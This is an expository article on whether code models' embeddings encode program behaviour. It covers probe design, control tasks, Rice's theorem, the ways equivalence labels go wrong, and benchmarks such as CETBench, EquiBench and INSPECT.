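# Semantic probing of code representations: can a program's behaviour be decoded from a model's embeddings?

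## Embeddings, probes and what they can show

Semantic probing tests whether the vectors that a neural network computes from source code reflect what a program does, or only its form, meaning its tokens, names, layout and structure. Programs that differ in form can behave the same. For example, a Python function that adds up a list with a loop and a running total is functionally equivalent to one whose body is the single line `return sum(xs)`, because both return the same result for every list of whole numbers. A small change in form can also change behaviour. Changing `i < n` to `i <= n` adds one character and can make a correct function run past the end of its list. If a model's vectors depend mostly on form, the two summing functions will lie far apart and the `<` and `<=` versions very close together. If they depend on behaviour, the reverse should be true.

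The answer matters in practice because programmers compare such vectors for clone detection and code search. Clone detection finds pairs of code fragments that are copies of each other or do the same thing. Code search ranks fragments by how well they match a query in natural language or code. If the vectors have lost a difference in behaviour, a tool that relies on them alone cannot recover it.

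### From tokens to one vector

Pre-trained code models are networks trained on a large body of source code before anyone adapts them to a particular task. The model splits the program text into tokens (`return`, an opening bracket, part of a variable name) and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to every token's vector, computed using the vectors of other tokens, so the vector for `total` on line 5 can come to depend on the line where `total` got its value. The vector for one token after one layer is a hidden state. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) examined two models in which a hidden state is a list of 2,048 numbers. A function of 300 tokens, run through forty layers, produces 12,000 such lists.

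The tokens a layer can draw on depend on the kind of model. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) built CodeBERT, a 125-million-parameter encoder in which every token's vector depends on the text before and after it. They trained it partly by hiding 15% of the tokens and having the model predict them from the text on both sides. Probing studies between 2020 and 2023 usually used CodeBERT and its relatives. Today's large language models are generative. They learn to predict the next token from the preceding ones, and a token's hidden state normally depends only on that token and those before it. The hidden state of the opening `def` in a Python function is therefore the same whatever the function goes on to do.

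That difference affects how thousands of hidden states are reduced to an embedding, a single vector for the whole piece of code. CodeBERT puts a special summary token at the front of the input, and Feng and colleagues used that token's final hidden state to represent the whole input. In a generative model, the summary has to come from the last token, because only its vector can draw on the full program. Both kinds of model also allow averaging the hidden states of all the tokens. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *How to get better embeddings with code pre-trained models?*, compared the two methods on five small models of the time and found that averaging gave better results on classification tasks, with the largest gains in the generative models. So a weak result from a summary token may be due to the choice of that token, and the model's other hidden states may hold more information.

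Another option is a model trained specifically to produce embeddings. Training moves the vectors of related inputs closer together and those of unrelated inputs further apart (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in the Latent Space*). Many current embedding models start from a generative model. Jina AI, for example, builds its code embedding models on Qwen2.5-Coder and uses the last token's vector as the embedding, with 896 or 1,536 dimensions depending on the model's size. Qin, Liao and colleagues (2025, *C2LLM Technical Report*) object that this compresses a file of perhaps thousands of tokens into one token's vector. They instead add a small module that learns how much weight to give each token.

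To compare two embeddings, search systems commonly use the cosine of the angle between them, as in *CodeXEmbed* (2024):

$$\mathrm{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

Here $q$ is the query's vector and $d$ is a candidate's vector. The value is 1 when they point the same way. The angles between vectors depend on what counted as "related" in the training pairs, so findings about a generative model's hidden states may not hold for an embedding model built from it.

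### A probing experiment, step by step

To test whether a model's vectors reveal that a function sorts a list, for example, researchers can collect functions and label each one yes or no. They run every function through the model without changing its weights and save one vector per function from each layer. For each layer, they train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the vector, then score it on functions kept out of the training set. Karmakar and Robbes (2023), in *INSPECT*, use this procedure on Java code and stress that the probe has access only to the vector, not to the program itself.

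A probe's score depends on which functions are held out and which layer is probed. If ten solutions to the same exercise are spread over the training and test sets, a probe can score well by recognising the exercise. Sun and colleagues therefore keep all solutions to a problem on the same side of the split when they probe for algorithm types, and Silva and colleagues do the same for software-engineering tasks. Probing every layer matters because different properties are easiest to decode at different depths. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe could identify the programming language at almost any layer, while the type of problem was easiest to predict near the middle of the generative models.

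The usual probe is linear. For a hidden state or embedding $h$ it computes

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The matrix $W$ holds one row of weights per class, and $b$ holds one constant per class. Each class's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ plus the class's constant, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes, this is equivalent to dividing the space of vectors with a flat boundary and classifying a program by the side its vector falls on. For a vector of 2,048 numbers, the boundary has 2,049 trainable values, one weight per number and a constant.

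A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer and computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W_2\,g(W_1 h))$, where $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero. With 1,000 hidden units, it has about two million weights. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves all the information in its input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. This matters especially for code, because a program's text and the rules of its language determine what the program does on a given input. If the vectors preserve the tokens, a large enough probe could in principle learn to interpret the program, and its success would then be due to what the probe had learned rather than what the model had computed.

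Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that anyone estimating how much information a representation carries should use the most powerful probe available, not a small one. They are right if that is the question, but by that standard the raw program text would do at least as well as any vector computed from it, since no computation on the text can add information about the program. Semantic probing needs to find out whether the model has made behaviour easy to decode, so it has to measure how hard the behaviour is to extract. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this directly by replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors.

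### What a score has to beat

A probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a baseline. The minimum baseline is the accuracy of random guessing or, when one label is more common, of always guessing that label. Many studies report AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

A probe can easily beat chance by detecting vocabulary alone. In an invented example, a test set has 500 functions, half of which sort a list, and the probe classifies 450 correctly (90%, against a chance level of 50%). A classifier trained only on the count of each word in the function, with no neural network, gets 440 right (88%), because functions that sort tend to contain words such as `sort`, `swap` and `pivot`. The evidence that the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary is then a difference of only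 ten functions.

Changing the functions would help more than enlarging the test set, which would only measure the two-point gap more precisely. Suppose the experimenter replaces all the telling names with arbitrary ones and drops the functions that call a library's sorting routine, and the word-count classifier's accuracy falls to 55%. If the probe still scores 85%, the vectors carry something besides vocabulary, though it could still be syntax, such as nested loops. If the probe drops to 57%, the vectors carried little besides vocabulary.

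A model trained only on English gives a more demanding comparison, because it has learned to process language in general but has not been trained on a code corpus. *What do pre-trained code models know about code?* (Karmakar and Robbes, 2021) probed models for misspelled type names in Java. Chance was 50%, BERT, an English model, reached 86.85%, and the best code model reached 97.20%, so most of the improvement over chance required no training on code. Networks with random weights can also do surprisingly well. Hewitt and Liang predicted English parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from the first layer of a trained language model, ELMo, and with 96.3% accuracy from a version whose context-processing layers were untrained.

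Another common check is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. When Silva and colleagues did this with probes for whether code passes its tests, the AUC fell to 0.50. They conclude that the signal lies in the representation and not in the probe's capacity, which seems too strong. A probe of any size trained on random labels can learn nothing that applies to new programs, so its AUC on held-out data should be near 0.50 wherever the original signal came from. Shuffling is good for catching leaks between training and test data, but it cannot show how much of the task the probe learned itself.

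Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to get at exactly this. Their real task was to tag each English word with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it fixed: if the draw makes "dog" an adverb, "dog" is an adverb in every sentence. Grammar is no help in predicting such tags. A probe has to identify the word from its vector and memorise the answer. They then define

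$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Their results for the first layer of ELMo show why accuracy alone misleads:

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

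All four probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units could learn arbitrary word-tag pairs almost as well as it learned grammar, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence of what ELMo encodes. Ranking layers by selectivity can also give the opposite order to ranking them by accuracy. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the first layer was slightly more accurate because word identity is easier to recover from that layer.

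Pimentel and colleagues object to the measure because the best possible solver of a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task an odd stand-in for language, where "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that was the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests supported the opposite conclusion. A suggested explanation is that the model's own representations can help with a random task. The control also rules out only memorising by the probe, not reliance on correlated vocabulary. In the sorting example, a probe could be highly selective and still depend on the word `pivot`. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore claims too much when it takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

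Control tasks are harder to design for code when labels such as "sorts a list" describe whole programs. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that these tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. Words recur, but most programs in a dataset occur only once, so giving each program a random label is the same as the shuffled-label test. One alternative is to assign random labels according to whatever property the probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for steps in a model's written reasoning, where the concern was that the probe could get the answer from a step's position. One control gives all steps at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among steps that share a position. A study of code could use program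 length, or the exercise a program solves, in place of position.

### Decodable, used or missing

Even a probe that passes all of these comparisons shows only that the property can be decoded from the vectors. Belinkov emphasises that this doesn't establish whether the model uses the property, since the experimenter trains the probe after the model is finished and scores it without using the model's output.

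In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the layer where a probe can decode an answer and the layer where a code model can use it. They wrote short Python programs whose answer is a single digit and asked the model for the answer. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the digit. They also copied the same hidden state into a second run of the model, whose prompt contained the question but no code, and let the remaining layers produce an answer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe usually succeeded at an earlier layer. Where both methods eventually agreed on the right digit, they did so on average 10.7 layers after the probe first succeeded, about 38% of the model's depth.

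In some programs the model never reached that point. When Chen and colleagues increased the depth of nested function calls from one to three, the share of programs that the model carried through to a correct answer fell from 61.1% to 2.5%. The layer at which the probe first succeeded hardly changed, so a probe alone would have missed this drop. The second test may understate how usable a hidden state is, because it removes the code, which later layers can still draw on in a normal run. Still, for programs where the model had not settled on an answer, putting the early hidden state back in near the output produced the correct digit in 22% to 38% of cases, so in those cases the model had the information but failed to use it.

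*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar split outside programming. It broke down a probe for true and false statements into smaller features of the model's activity. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers, while deleting an equal number that mattered only to the probe changed 6%.

In code search, "using" a property has a simpler meaning, which is that the property affects how results are ranked. The gap between what can be decoded and what is used can be just as large here. A probe can put all its weight on the few directions that separate sorting functions from the rest, whereas cosine similarity adds up every dimension. If most dimensions vary with naming and layout, a perfectly decodable property may barely affect the ranking.

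A probe can fail even when the information is present. The training set may have been too small, averaging may have blurred a detail that a single token's hidden state preserves, or the information may be in a form that no flat boundary can separate. When Hewitt and Liang predicted which word in a sentence each other word depends on, their simplest probe reached 89.0% and a nonlinear one 92.3%, but the nonlinear probe was also much better at memorising, so the gain is hard to interpret. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, probes recovered little about the count from certain middle-layer hidden states, yet swapping those states changed the model's answer. A failed probe is still useful to someone choosing an embedding model, because a search tool has only the final vector and can't use a detail that survives only in one token's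 hidden state.

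## Turning a program's meaning into labels

A probe learns from labels, and a semantic label should record what a program does, not how someone wrote it. For one short program, a person can work out the label by hand. An experiment with thousands of programs needs an automatic method, and different methods can label the same programs differently. Three Python functions show how:

```python
def range_sum(n): return sum(range(1, n + 1))
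def formula(n):   return n * (n + 1) // 2
def short_sum(n): return sum(range(1, n))
```

Python's `range` stops one short of its second argument, so `range_sum` adds the whole numbers from 1 to n. `formula` gets the same total by multiplying and halving. `short_sum` lacks the `+ 1`, so it leaves out n.

| n | `range_sum` | `formula` | `short_sum` |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
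| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

`range_sum` is nearly identical to `short_sum` in form, but its behaviour matches that of `formula` whenever n is 0 or more. For negative n, `range_sum` and `short_sum` both add up an empty range and return 0, while `formula` returns a positive number when n is −2 or less.

### Outputs and traces

The usual definition of a program's meaning is its input-output behaviour. Write $[\![P]\!](x)$ for the output of program $P$ on input $x$, and leave it undefined if $P$ never stops. Two programs are functionally equivalent on a set $D$ of allowed inputs if

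$$[\![P]\!](x) = [\![Q]\!](x) \quad \text{for every } x \in D$$

where two undefined results also count as equal.

A finer definition treats a program's meaning as the set of its execution traces over all allowed inputs. An execution trace is the sequence of states that the program passes through on one input, where each state holds the current values of the program's variables. If `range_sum` is written as a loop, its running total for n = 4 goes 0, 1, 3, 6, 10. For the same input, `formula` computes 20 and then 10. The total in `short_sum` goes 0, 1, 3, 6, which matches the correct loop's total except that the last step is missing.

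The two definitions can group the same programs differently. `range_sum` belongs with `formula` by output, but its trace looks much more like that of the function with the bug. Both definitions are valid, but a probe trained on traces tests whether a model captures how a program computes its answer rather than what the answer is.

### Why no procedure can label every program

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in a 1951 dissertation, concerns properties that depend only on a program's input-output behaviour, such as "sorts its input" or "returns the sum from 1 to n". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. The theorem does not cover "contains a loop", because that depends on the program's text.

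The proof starts from the halting problem. If a function `halts(p, x)` always correctly reported whether program `p` stops on input `x`, one could write a program `d(p)` that runs forever when `halts(p, p)` returns yes and stops when it returns no. Given its own text as input, `d` would stop exactly when `halts` reports that it doesn't, so `halts` cannot exist.

Now suppose someone had a function `is_sum(p)` that correctly reported whether `p` returns the sum from 1 to n for every n of 0 or more. Take any program `a` and any input `i`, and build this:

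```python
def t(n):
    a(i)
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

If `a` stops on `i`, `t` returns the right sum for every such n. If `a` runs forever, `t` never returns anything. Checking `t` with `is_sum` would therefore solve the halting problem. The same argument works with any other behaviour in place of the last line.

The same construction shows that program equivalence is undecidable, since a perfect equivalence checker could determine whether `a` stops by comparing `t` with `formula`. Equivalence is undecidable even for well-structured programs, as the title of *Well structured program equivalence is highly undecidable* (2011) states.

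Particular programs can still be labelled despite the theorem. For example, a two-line proof shows that `range_sum` and `formula` agree for every n of 0 or more, because both return 0 at n = 0 and going from n to n + 1 adds n + 1 to each. The theorem rules out a single method that always finishes and is right about every program, so a practical method has to make some mistakes, leave some programs unlabelled, or stick to a restricted kind of program. The same limit applies to probes, because a model with a probe on top is itself a program that always finishes. But a probing experiment only measures how well the probe does on a sample, and the theorem doesn't restrict that.

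For programs that always stop, one input that gives different outputs is enough to prove the label "different", as n = 4 does for `range_sum` and `short_sum`. But when there are infinitely many possible inputs, no finite number of matching outputs proves equivalence, so the label "same" needs either a proof or some trust that the programs also agree on untested inputs.

### What counts as the same behaviour

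Even with a perfect checker, someone must decide which aspects of two programs' behaviour to compare. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) strictly defines two programs as equivalent if, on every input, they return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same effects on the outside world, and either both stop or both run forever. In practice, the paper uses a weaker condition, requiring only that both versions get the same result on each of a project's tests.

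Whether the three functions are equivalent depends mostly on which inputs are allowed. `range_sum` and `formula` are equivalent if n must be an integer of 0 or more, but not if n can be negative. They also differ if n can be a float, because `formula(4.0)` returns 10.0 and `range_sum(4.0)` raises an error.

Termination raises a similar problem. A loop that counts up from 1 until it reaches exactly n + 1 gives the right sum for n of 0 or more and never stops for n = −2. A tester has to stop the program at some point, and then cannot tell whether it was endless or just slow. Whoever defines the labels must also decide whether speed and side effects count as part of a program's meaning. For n = 10 billion, `range_sum` performs ten billion additions and `formula` needs three arithmetic operations. They return the same number, but a user with a two-second limit would get an answer only from `formula`.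 Similarly, adding a `print` line to `range_sum` changes what appears on the screen but not the return value.

Integer overflow can break an equivalence when the code is translated into another language. Python's integers can grow without limit, but Java's `int` wraps round to negative numbers above 2,147,483,647. For n = 50,000, a Java loop returns the correct 1,250,025,000, but the Java version of `formula` first multiplies 50,000 by 50,001, which exceeds the limit, and returns −897,458,648.

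In *EquiBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) define equivalence separately for each part of their dataset of 2,400 program pairs in six categories. For graphics-processor code, they ignore rounding errors. For assembly code, they compare only the registers that hold the output. For contest solutions, they count only inputs that the problem statement allows. For one set of C programs, they compare the programs' internal states. Their example of a non-equivalent pair in that set is two programs that both return 0, although one sets a variable to 1 on the way, so the pair would have been equivalent if they had compared only outputs.

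### What each source of labels gets wrong

The table shows how common label sources would treat the three functions. "No label" means that the method does not produce that pair.

| Label source | `range_sum` and `formula` | `range_sum` and `short_sum` | `formula` and `short_sum` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs for all whole numbers | different | different | different |
| Outputs for n ≥ 0 | same | different | different |
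| Static analysis of the return type | same | same | same |
| Execution traces at n = 4 | different | different | different |
| One test, n = 0 | same | same | same |
| Two tests, n = 0 and n = 4 | same | different | different |
| Contest verdicts, n up to 100 | same | different | different |
| Contest verdicts, n up to 10 billion | different | no label | different |
| Tag for the method used | different | same | different |
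| Description: "adds the numbers from 1 to n" | same | different | different |
| Behaviour-preserving edits, such as renaming | no label | no label | no label |
| Mutation of `range_sum` | no label | different | no label |

**Static analysis** derives facts from the program text without running it. A sound analysis guarantees those facts for every input, but they are less precise. Abstract interpretation, for example, tracks approximate sets of values instead of exact ones. For short programs, static methods can even provide a full proof. Li and colleagues took their assembly pairs, 14 lines long on average, from a tool that searches for faster versions of a program. They labelled a pair equivalent if the tool could verify it and non-equivalent if a test failed. Simpler properties, such as whether a function contains a loop, may be readable from the syntax, so a probe can score perfectly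 by learning the syntactic rule, with no knowledge of behaviour.

**Execution traces** are exact for the recorded runs but give no information about other runs. They also easily pick up details of how the code is written. A trace that stores variable names or line numbers changes when a programmer renames the variable `total` or inserts a blank line, even though the computation is the same.

**Test suites** label two programs the same if both pass. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how often this label is wrong. They asked six language models to simplify or speed up Python programs, then ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs. GPT-4 proposed the rules for which inputs were allowed, and people checked them. Of 3,538 rewrites, 933 gave a different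 output at least once, and 202 of these (about 22%) still passed their dataset's own tests. So at least 7% of the rewrites that passed the tests behaved differently from the original. More tests did not help much, since the dataset with 21 tests per problem missed slightly more of the changed programs than the one with three.

**Solutions to the same contest problem** are the most plentiful source of labels, because contest sites hold millions of submissions with verdicts. Researchers treat two accepted solutions as equivalent, and an accepted and a rejected one as non-equivalent, but some accepted programs are wrong. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), AI agents wrote new tests for 106 AtCoder contest problems. One agent's tests exposed 589 wrong programs among 20,375 accepted ones, and pooling five sets of tests raised the count to 906, or 4.4%. If these were spread evenly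 across the problems, about 9% of pairs of accepted solutions would contain at least one wrong program. *Codehacks* (2025) reports that an earlier check of 939 problems found wrong accepted solutions in 43.1% of them.

Adding tests can introduce the opposite error, rejecting correct programs. DeepMind released CodeContests, a dataset of about 13,600 contest problems that several equivalence datasets draw on, with its AlphaCode system. It made extra tests by altering existing ones, and *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that extra tests and filtering cut the estimated rate of wrong programs passing from 62% to 4%. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, later found that only 67.1% of the generated tests obeyed the rules of their problems. For more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems they examined, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions.

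Many contest problems have several right answers. In one, the program must print an order for a set of tasks, some of which must come before others. Two correct programs can print different orders for the same input, so they are not functionally equivalent, but a contest verdict puts them in the same class.

Time limits also cause labelling errors. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (*Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, 2026) built a dataset called PolyHuman from CodeContests and counted every failed submission as incorrect, including those that ran out of time. Under that rule, a contest with large inputs would give `range_sum` and `formula` different labels. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using only submissions rejected for a wrong answer.

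Labels from programming contests also correlate with the surface form of the code. Solutions to the same problem read the same input format and often copy variable names from the problem statement. A probe that predicts whether two programs solve the same problem could therefore score well using only the lines that read input.

**Algorithm tags**, such as "dynamic programming" or "greedy", describe a program's method, not its result. They give `range_sum` and `formula` different labels, but give the buggy function the same label as the correct one. If a site tags problems instead of solutions, a program can carry a tag for a method it doesn't use. Tags also correlate with vocabulary. For example, a Python program that uses a heap usually imports `heapq`.

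**Natural-language descriptions** come closest to what a person searching for code would type, but they leave out cases. "Adds the numbers from 1 to n" does not specify what should happen at n = −2. Descriptions also tend to repeat words from the names in the code, and they can be out of date. Checking them still requires tests, which most code lacks. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) started with 252 Python projects, but only 12 yielded functions with at least half their code covered by working tests.

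**Behaviour-preserving edits** can solve the labelling problem only if they change a program's form and leave its behaviour the same, which is harder to ensure than it seems. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) applied 39 published edits that were supposed to preserve behaviour to C and C++ functions, and checked up to 20 results for each by hand. They found that 23 of the 39 changed what the code did.

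Even correct edits can reveal the label. Renaming is the most common edit, used in 25 of the 28 publications that Hort and colleagues surveyed, and one renaming scheme replaces every name with `VAR_` and a number. If each "same" pair is a program and its renamed copy, and each "different" pair is two untouched programs, a classifier can get every label right by checking whether `VAR_` occurs.

**Mutations** are edits meant to change a program's behaviour. `short_sum` is a mutation of `range_sum`, and one test confirms that it is wrong. Other mutations leave behaviour unchanged, so the label needs checking. If only the wrong programs have been edited, a probe may learn to recognise edited code rather than wrong behaviour.

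### CETBench: matched edits

One remedy is to use the same kinds of edit for both labels. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) does this in CETBench, a benchmark of 4,800 pairs of Python programs. It defines seven types of edit, each with one version that preserves the program's behaviour and one that breaks it. For example, the preserving version of one edit negates an `if` condition and swaps the two branches, while the breaking version negates the condition without swapping the branches. The other types cover renaming, loops, conditions, true/false variables, the order of statements and the layout of expressions.

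Oza and colleagues started with pairs of contest submissions, which could be identical copies, two correct solutions to one problem, a correct and an incorrect solution, or solutions to different problems. Their generator then applied one to five edits. In half the pairs, every edit preserved the program's behaviour, and in the other half at least one broke it. They ran all the problem's tests on the edited programs and kept a preserving edit only if the program still passed and a breaking edit only if at least one test failed.

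They used the pairs to question language models directly, not to train probes. The table gives the percentage of correct yes-or-no answers before and after the edits, for a small open model and for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025.

| Starting pair | Edits | Right answer after editing | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | preserving | same | 99.0 → 98.0 | 100 → 90.5 |
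| Identical copies | breaking | different | 100 → 30.5 | 100 → 93.0 |
| Two correct solutions | preserving | same | 78.7 → 76.9 | 57.1 → 54.8 |
| Two correct solutions | breaking | different | 80.7 → 39.7 | 50.4 → 92.6 |
| Correct and incorrect | preserving | different | 42.9 → 47.6 | 85.2 → 88.2 |
| Correct and incorrect | breaking | different | 44.0 → 61.4 | 85.2 → 96.9 |

Both models were right about nearly all pairs that solved different problems. Averaged over all the categories, Qwen scored 69.2% after the edits, below the 75% that a constant answer of "different" would score, since three quarters of the edited pairs are non-equivalent. With the two labels weighted equally, GPT-5.1 went from 84.7% to 83.9%.

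Qwen's 30.5% on broken copies is good evidence that it relied on form, usually calling two programs the same when they looked alike. GPT-5.1's 92.6% on broken versions of correct solutions is harder to interpret, because it had already called about half of such pairs different before they were broken. Oza and colleagues read models' written reasoning and found many correct answers of this kind with the wrong justification. The models cited the difference in algorithm and missed the edit.

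The labels may also partly explain GPT-5.1's low score on pairs of correct solutions. The prompt includes the question of whether the programs give identical outputs "for any input" but not the problem statement, so the model has no information about which inputs are allowed. Given `range_sum` and `formula`, a model that accounted for n = −2 would answer "different" and be marked wrong. Oza and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it would be consistent with the older GPT-4o's higher score on the same pairs (73.0% against 57.1% before the preserving edits).

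Even when the edits are matched, surface clues to the label can remain. The breaking version of renaming changes one occurrence of a variable to a new random name, which in Python usually leaves that name undefined. A simple code checker would flag this without working out what the program does. When Oza and colleagues built a test set without renaming, GPT-4o's accuracy on broken pairs fell from 81.0% to 75.5% for identical copies and from 77.4% to 65.5% for two correct solutions.

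Fine-tuning raises the same doubt. After training on a mixture of edited and unedited pairs, Qwen recognised 82.7% of the broken copies, up from 30.5%. The training and test problems were different, but the seven edit types were the same, so the model may have learned what those particular mistakes look like. A small network that reads syntax trees, trained on edited pairs, reached only 50.7% when the two labels were weighted equally, which suggests that the cues are not trivial to pick up. The test pairs come from just eight easy contest problems, which is a narrow base for conclusions about code in general.

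### Pairs that people wrote independently

Li and colleagues tested 17 models on EquiBench in early 2025 and found that scores depended heavily on the source of the program pairs. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an accuracy of 78.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. The 17 models averaged 76.4% on contest programs with renamed variables and 67.3% on solutions with different algorithms. In the graphics-processor category, the equivalent pairs are versions of one computation that a compiler tool has restructured heavily, and the non-equivalent pairs come from different computations. o3-mini recognised 90.5% of the non-equivalent pairs in this category but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones, as one would expect if it mistook large differences in form for differences in behaviour.

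PolyHuman, which has programs in C++, Java and Python, allows a similar comparison. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 97% on an older benchmark of Python functions with small synthetic edits, but between 80% and 84% on pairs of accepted solutions that different people had written in the same language. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues take the drop as evidence that synthetic pairs overstate how well models understand code. They probably do, but it is uncertain by how much. The synthetic functions average eight lines and the human programs between 35 and 110, so length could account for some of the drop. Some of the "equivalent" pairs will also contain an accepted program with a bug, or two programs that print different valid answers, and on those pairs the benchmark marks a correct answer of "not equivalent" as wrong.

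## Detecting corrupted code: the INSPECT tests

An easy way to get thousands of labelled programs is to take methods that compile and break half of them in a known way. Each method can then be labelled "original" or "corrupted" automatically. Karmakar and Robbes applied this technique to code models in their 2021 pilot study. They knew of only one earlier probe of a code model, which tested whether the model's vectors revealed the programming language. By 2023 they had expanded the pilot's four tasks into a suite of 15, called INSPECT. The code models in both studies date from 2020 to 2022, and the largest has 223 million parameters, so the scores are out of date. The labels are still in use, and some of them are still called "semantic".

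### The pilot

Karmakar and Robbes took methods from compilable Java projects and built four tasks, each with 10,000 examples split evenly among the classes. The probe had to predict a method's length in tokens (five ranges), the kind of syntax-tree node a piece of code belongs to (20 kinds), the method's cyclomatic complexity (ten values) and whether any of its type names were misspelled. They described these as tests of surface, syntactic, structural and semantic information, respectively.

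They ran a linear probe on every layer of four models. BERT, the baseline, was trained on English text. CodeBERT and the smaller CodeBERTa were trained on code and its documentation. GraphCodeBERT was also trained on data-flow information, which links each variable to the places its value comes from. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Length | Syntax node | Complexity | Misspelled types |
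|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 50.00 |
| BERT | 76.05 | 89.90 | 42.65 | 86.85 |
| CodeBERT | 68.15 | 89.45 | 41.40 | 93.85 |
| CodeBERTa | 70.35 | 92.55 | 40.80 | 90.10 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 71.10 | 85.50 | 46.70 | 97.20 |

BERT was the best of the four models at predicting code length, and it beat two of the three code models on both syntax nodes and complexity. The misspelled-type test was the only one on which all three code models beat it.

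In the pilot's test for misspelled types, the probe on GraphCodeBERT scored higher with 100 training examples than the probe on BERT did with 10,000. A probe with hundreds of weights can't learn much from 100 examples unless the two classes already lie well apart, so GraphCodeBERT's vectors must clearly separate misspelled from correct types. The pilot found no similar result for syntax nodes or complexity.

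No single layer was best for every task. The code models' accuracy rose and fell from layer to layer, while BERT's was fairly even, although its layers do specialise on English. More training data smoothed out the differences between layers, so some of the peaks seen with small samples may reflect how easily information can be learned from a layer rather than whether the layer contains it.

### What each corruption tests

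INSPECT added other kinds of damage: swapping tokens, switching an identifier, and switching a keyword, either for an arbitrary one or for a compatible one. All of these are mutations, and they differ a great deal in what a probe needs in order to notice them. Consider an invented method that adds the numbers from 1 to n:

```java
int sumTo(int n) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) {
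        total += i;
    }
    return total;
}
```

These corruptions of it are also invented:

| Corruption | Example | What happens | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled type | `itn total = 0;` | does not compile | the spelling of one word |
| Swapped tokens | `total int = 0;` | does not compile | the order of two words |
| Switched keyword | `while (int i = 1; i <= n; i++)` | does not compile | `while` before a `for` header |
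| Switched identifier | `return i;` | does not compile | `i` exists only inside the loop |
| Switched identifier | `total += n;` | returns n² | the method's name |
| Compatible keyword | `for (long i = 1; i <= n; i++)` | same result for almost every n | `long` is less usual here |

Karmakar and Robbes class the misspelled type as semantic because the damaged code is still grammatical. Java's grammar allows `itn total = 0;`, since `itn` could be the name of a class, and the compiler rejects it only when it looks for that class and finds none. Compiler writers call this stage semantic analysis, so the usage is standard, but it has little to do with behaviour. The corrupted method doesn't compile, so it never runs and has no behaviour to represent. Changing `<=` to `<` in the loop would alter what the method returns without affecting the label.

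The task is also solvable by spelling alone. The pilot's misspellings were made by swapping neighbouring letters. With one swap per name, Java's eight primitive types have only 29 possible misspellings, such as `itn` and `nit` for `int` and five for `boolean`. A program that searched each method for those 29 strings would get nearly every label right. BERT has learned how English words are spelled, and in a code model's training data `int` is extremely common while `itn` almost never appears. GraphCodeBERT's success with 100 examples is what one would expect if a rare string stands out sharply in its vectors.

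The switched identifier is a better test. Detecting that `return i;` is wrong requires information about where `i` was declared and where its scope ends, which Troshin and Chirkova's data-flow tasks test more directly. The error in `total += n;` is harder still to detect, because the code is valid. It correctly computes n², and only the method's name suggests that it should return a sum. A probe that flags this line has detected that it is unusual in its context, which doesn't require working out what the method returns.

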